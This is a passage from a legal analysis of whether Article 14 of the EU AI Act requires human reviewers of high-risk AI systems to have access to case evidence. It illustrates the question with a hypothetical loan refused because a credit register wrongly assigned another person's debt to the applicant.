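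But the word "effectively" does not specify how much access is enough. Enough could mean the register entry the system used, or a bank statement that might contradict it. Access also does not guarantee that reviewers will find errors, as the mammography experiments showed, and Fink doubts that people are good at double-checking the accuracy of algorithmic outputs in general. An implied duty could therefore require only that the reviewer have a realistic chance of finding an error, because no provider could guarantee that the reviewer would find it.

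The implied duty also falls on the provider, which may have no control over the evidence. The provider can add a button that opens a document, but someone else has to supply the document.

### The argument for dividing the duty

Article 14(3)(b) offers a way around this problem, because the provider can identify measures for the deployer to carry out. Together with Articles 13 and 26, it could divide the work as follows:

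1. The provider tests the system and finds out which errors a reviewer cannot see in the output or explanation.
2. It specifies in the instructions for use what evidence would expose them.
3. The deployer gives reviewers access to that evidence, along with the training and time to use it.
4. The deployer reports problems back, and the provider updates the instructions.

Each step has some basis in the Act. Article 13 requires the instructions to include the oversight measures, and Article 26 requires deployers to follow the instructions and support their reviewers. Article 72 requires providers to monitor their systems after sale. Corrêa and colleagues see this monitoring as a way for providers to learn from deployers whether the oversight measures work.

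Laux and Ruschemeier argue that deployers should help make reviewers aware of automation bias to the extent that deployers control its causes, such as workload. By analogy, a deployer that controls the case files should be responsible for reviewers' access to them.

This division fits what each party knows, but it depends on their cooperation. Corrêa and colleagues criticise the Act for giving providers most of the power to choose oversight measures, even though deployers know more about where and how a system will operate. They add that the Act does not require providers and deployers to cooperate on these measures before a system is first used, and recommend that they do so anyway.

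Poor cooperation between provider and deployer can make a sensible oversight measure impossible. Corrêa and colleagues suggest that a deployer might want reviewers to check a case independently before seeing the system's output. The deployer cannot easily arrange this if the provider's interface displays the output as soon as a case opens. Even a reviewer with every relevant record could then start with the system's answer in mind.

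The division also gives providers a reason to keep their instructions short. Telling users to check ten documents makes a product look expensive to use, and a competitor might ask only for "appropriate human review". Article 26(3) leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources when carrying out the provider's measures, so a bank given vague instructions could claim that a quick look at the score was its way of organising the review. The main argument against the bank would then be its duty to provide "necessary support".

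### One refused loan under each reading

The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, lists credit scoring that can deny people a loan as an example of a high-risk use. The Act does not cover every credit score, and Laux and Ruschemeier think it probably does not cover the one in the SCHUFA case, because the system behind that score is unlikely to meet the legal definition of AI.

Suppose a bank buys a machine-learning system that does meet the definition. It scores loan applicants from 0 to 1,000 and recommends refusing anyone below 500. A nurse applies for an €8,000 loan and scores 410. The system gives the explanation "main factor: unpaid debt of €2,300". The debt appears under her name in the credit register, but it belongs to another woman with the same name and date of birth. A loan officer has to accept or reject the recommendation.

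| Reading | What the provider must supply | What the bank must supply | What the loan officer can consult |
|---|---|---|---|
| No duty | Information on accuracy and limitations, an intelligible score, a way to override it | A trained officer with authority to override | The score and explanation |
| Implied duty | A system through which the officer can reach evidence of such errors | An officer who uses the system as instructed | At least the full register entry |
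| Divided duty | Instructions that warn of mistaken identity and specify what to check | Access to that evidence and time to read it | The register entry and the applicant's past addresses |

If Article 14 does not require access to case facts, the officer can refuse the loan without any breach of the article. The officer can understand the score, the explanation of what the system used is accurate, and the override button works, but the officer has no reason to press it.

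Under an implied duty, the provider would have to do more than display the score. It might link the officer's screen to the full register entry, which gives the debtor's address as Hamburg. The entry helps only if the officer can also find out that the applicant has always lived in Munich, and it is the bank, not the provider, that has her past addresses on file.

Dividing the duty between the provider and the bank would let officers compare the two records. The provider knows from testing that people with common names are sometimes assigned each other's debts, so it would tell officers to compare addresses before refusing someone because of a single debt. The bank would let them open both records. The provider would be mainly at fault if it knew of the problem and left it out of the instructions, while the fault would be the bank's if it ignored the instruction to save time.

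It may be that neither company has the decisive record. If the register contained only names and dates of birth, the officer could not compare addresses and would have to ask the applicant or the creditor. Fink argues that even if humans are poor at checking outputs, they can provide the "ear" that people affected by a decision are entitled to. In this case, listening to the applicant would also be the best way to check the output, because she could immediately explain that the debt was not hers.

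Under Article 86, the applicant could also ask for an explanation after the refusal. If the bank told her about the €2,300 debt, she could dispute it, but by then she might have lost the flat she needed the money for.

Proportionality limits how much checking the bank has to do. Suppose it refuses 2,000 applications a year, 600 of them mainly because of a single debt, and 100 of those 600 refusals result from mistaken identity. If comparing addresses takes five minutes per case, checking all 600 would take 50 hours a year. If the checks found 80 of the 100 errors, they would take less than 40 minutes of staff time per error found. That would be hard to call disproportionate for a bank, although demanding several years of statements from all 2,000 applicants might be.

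The bank cannot rely on the AI Act alone, whichever reading of Article 14 is correct. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a decision may still count as automated under Article 22 of the GDPR even if the provider and deployer have met the AI Act's oversight duties. A bank whose officers nearly always follow the score could therefore comply with Article 14 and still break data protection law.

### Which reading the wording supports

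The divided duty fits this example best because it gives each company a task it can perform. It also avoids the main practical objection to an implied duty, which is that providers do not hold the files.

However, Article 14(3)(b) does not list evidence among the measures a provider must identify. A provider could choose training and a second reviewer instead. Anyone who claimed that these were not enough would have to argue that neither could expose the error and that the oversight was therefore not effective. The divided reading thus depends on the word "effectively", as the implied duty does, and its main advantage is that it settles who does what.

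Article 14 can be read as requiring independent access to case facts, but its wording does not clearly require that reading. The reading is most persuasive where a system makes recommendations about individuals, the provider relies on a reviewer to correct them, and an obtainable record would reveal a known type of error. It is weak for systems that people oversee by monitoring general performance. A court could also accept that reviewers need the data the system used, but not require access to sources the system never had. Reviewers could then detect that the system had misread a register entry, but not that the entry itself was false.

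### Which legal scholars discuss case facts

The legal literature on Article 14 focuses much more on understanding the system than on the evidence in a case. Constantino (2022), in *Exploring article 14 of the EU AI proposal*, criticised the draft for placing little emphasis on what overseers are responsible for. Some of this uncertainty remains in the final Act. According to *Human oversight of AI systems*, a law firm's article from In Principle, the Act clearly calls for human oversight but is less clear about the particular duties of organisations that use AI.

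Fink's commentary on Article 14, a book chapter from May 2026, groups the requirements under the overseer's authority, comprehension of the system and working environment. Access to records would fit best under working environment, along with time and workload. But Leiden University's summary of the chapter refers only to comprehension of the system and doesn't mention case evidence. Fink warns against making civil servants formally responsible for decisions they lack the understanding or time to influence. An official without the case file is in much the same position.

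Laux and Ruschemeier do not discuss whether reviewers can see the evidence in a case. They list the information presented to the user among the factors that can cause automation bias, but they focus mainly on awareness of the bias, who is responsible for it and how anyone could prove it.

Sterz and colleagues go further in their point about the system's input, which would support showing the officer the register entry in the credit example. They do not ask whether the officer should also have evidence from outside the system.

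Corrêa and colleagues come closest to addressing the question. In one of their examples, a teacher speaks to a student with poor marks and learns of an undiagnosed health problem or of siblings who need care, facts that the marks did not contain. But when they discuss Article 26, they want deployers to provide "contextual knowledge" about matters such as the groups of people affected and the geographical setting. A loan officer could know a lot about borrowers in Munich and still not know whose debt was in the register.

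### Application dates, guidelines and the draft standard

Providers do not yet have to comply with Article 14. The law firm Cooley reports that the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act and entered into force on 27 July 2026. The high-risk rules would have started to apply to Annex III systems six days later. Under the new timetable on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III uses, such as credit scoring and decisions on public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to systems in products that Annex I covers, such as medical devices.

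The amending regulation lists late technical standards among the reasons for the changes, as well as delays in setting up national authorities and procedures for assessing systems. It also weakens the general duty on AI literacy, meaning the skills and knowledge people need to use AI sensibly. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff had enough AI literacy, but now have to take measures to support its development. The weaker duty makes the specific requirements for reviewers in Article 26 more important.

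The Commission's published guidelines on prohibited AI practices cover the ban in Article 5(1)(d), which refers to verifiable facts. They explain when a system is prohibited but don't address what a reviewer must see when a system is allowed. Article 96 also requires the Commission to prepare guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems, including those in Article 14, and these would be the natural place to explain whether "effectively" includes access to case facts.

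A European standard is due to provide more detailed rules. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists human oversight among the topics on which the Commission has asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for technical standards. If the Commission publishes a reference to the finished standard in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard will be presumed to comply with the requirements it covers.

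DIN, the German standards body, published the draft on oversight, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), in August and accepted public comments until 7 October. The table of contents includes clauses on interpreting outputs, testing for automation bias, measures for deployers, and ways to disregard, override or reverse an output. No heading mentions case files, source records or other evidence about the person concerned.

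A clause may require more than its heading shows. A requirement to consult evidence could fit under "Specification of deployer-implemented oversight measures", which corresponds closely to the divided duty. But according to BSI's page on the draft, *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*, the standard is mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. A bank that only uses a purchased system is not its main audience, although it holds the files.

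The draft also has a clause headed "Manual reviewer independence mechanisms" for remote biometric identification. The heading refers to independence between reviewers and does not mention independent sources, which matches the weaker interpretation of paragraph 5. Hiding the first reviewer's answer from the second would prevent copying, but it would not help if both were comparing the same two similar faces.

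Sterz and colleagues point out that following a standard creates only a presumption of compliance, so courts will still have to decide whether a particular system's oversight is effective. The refused loan applicant could argue that a review unable to detect mistaken identity was ineffective, even if the provider had followed every clause of the standard.

The clause on testing for automation bias could provide evidence for such a case. Laux and Ruschemeier expected lawmakers and standards bodies to be reluctant to require costly experiments for every high-risk system. If providers do test reviewers, some of the planted errors should be impossible to detect from the screen alone, such as false register entries.
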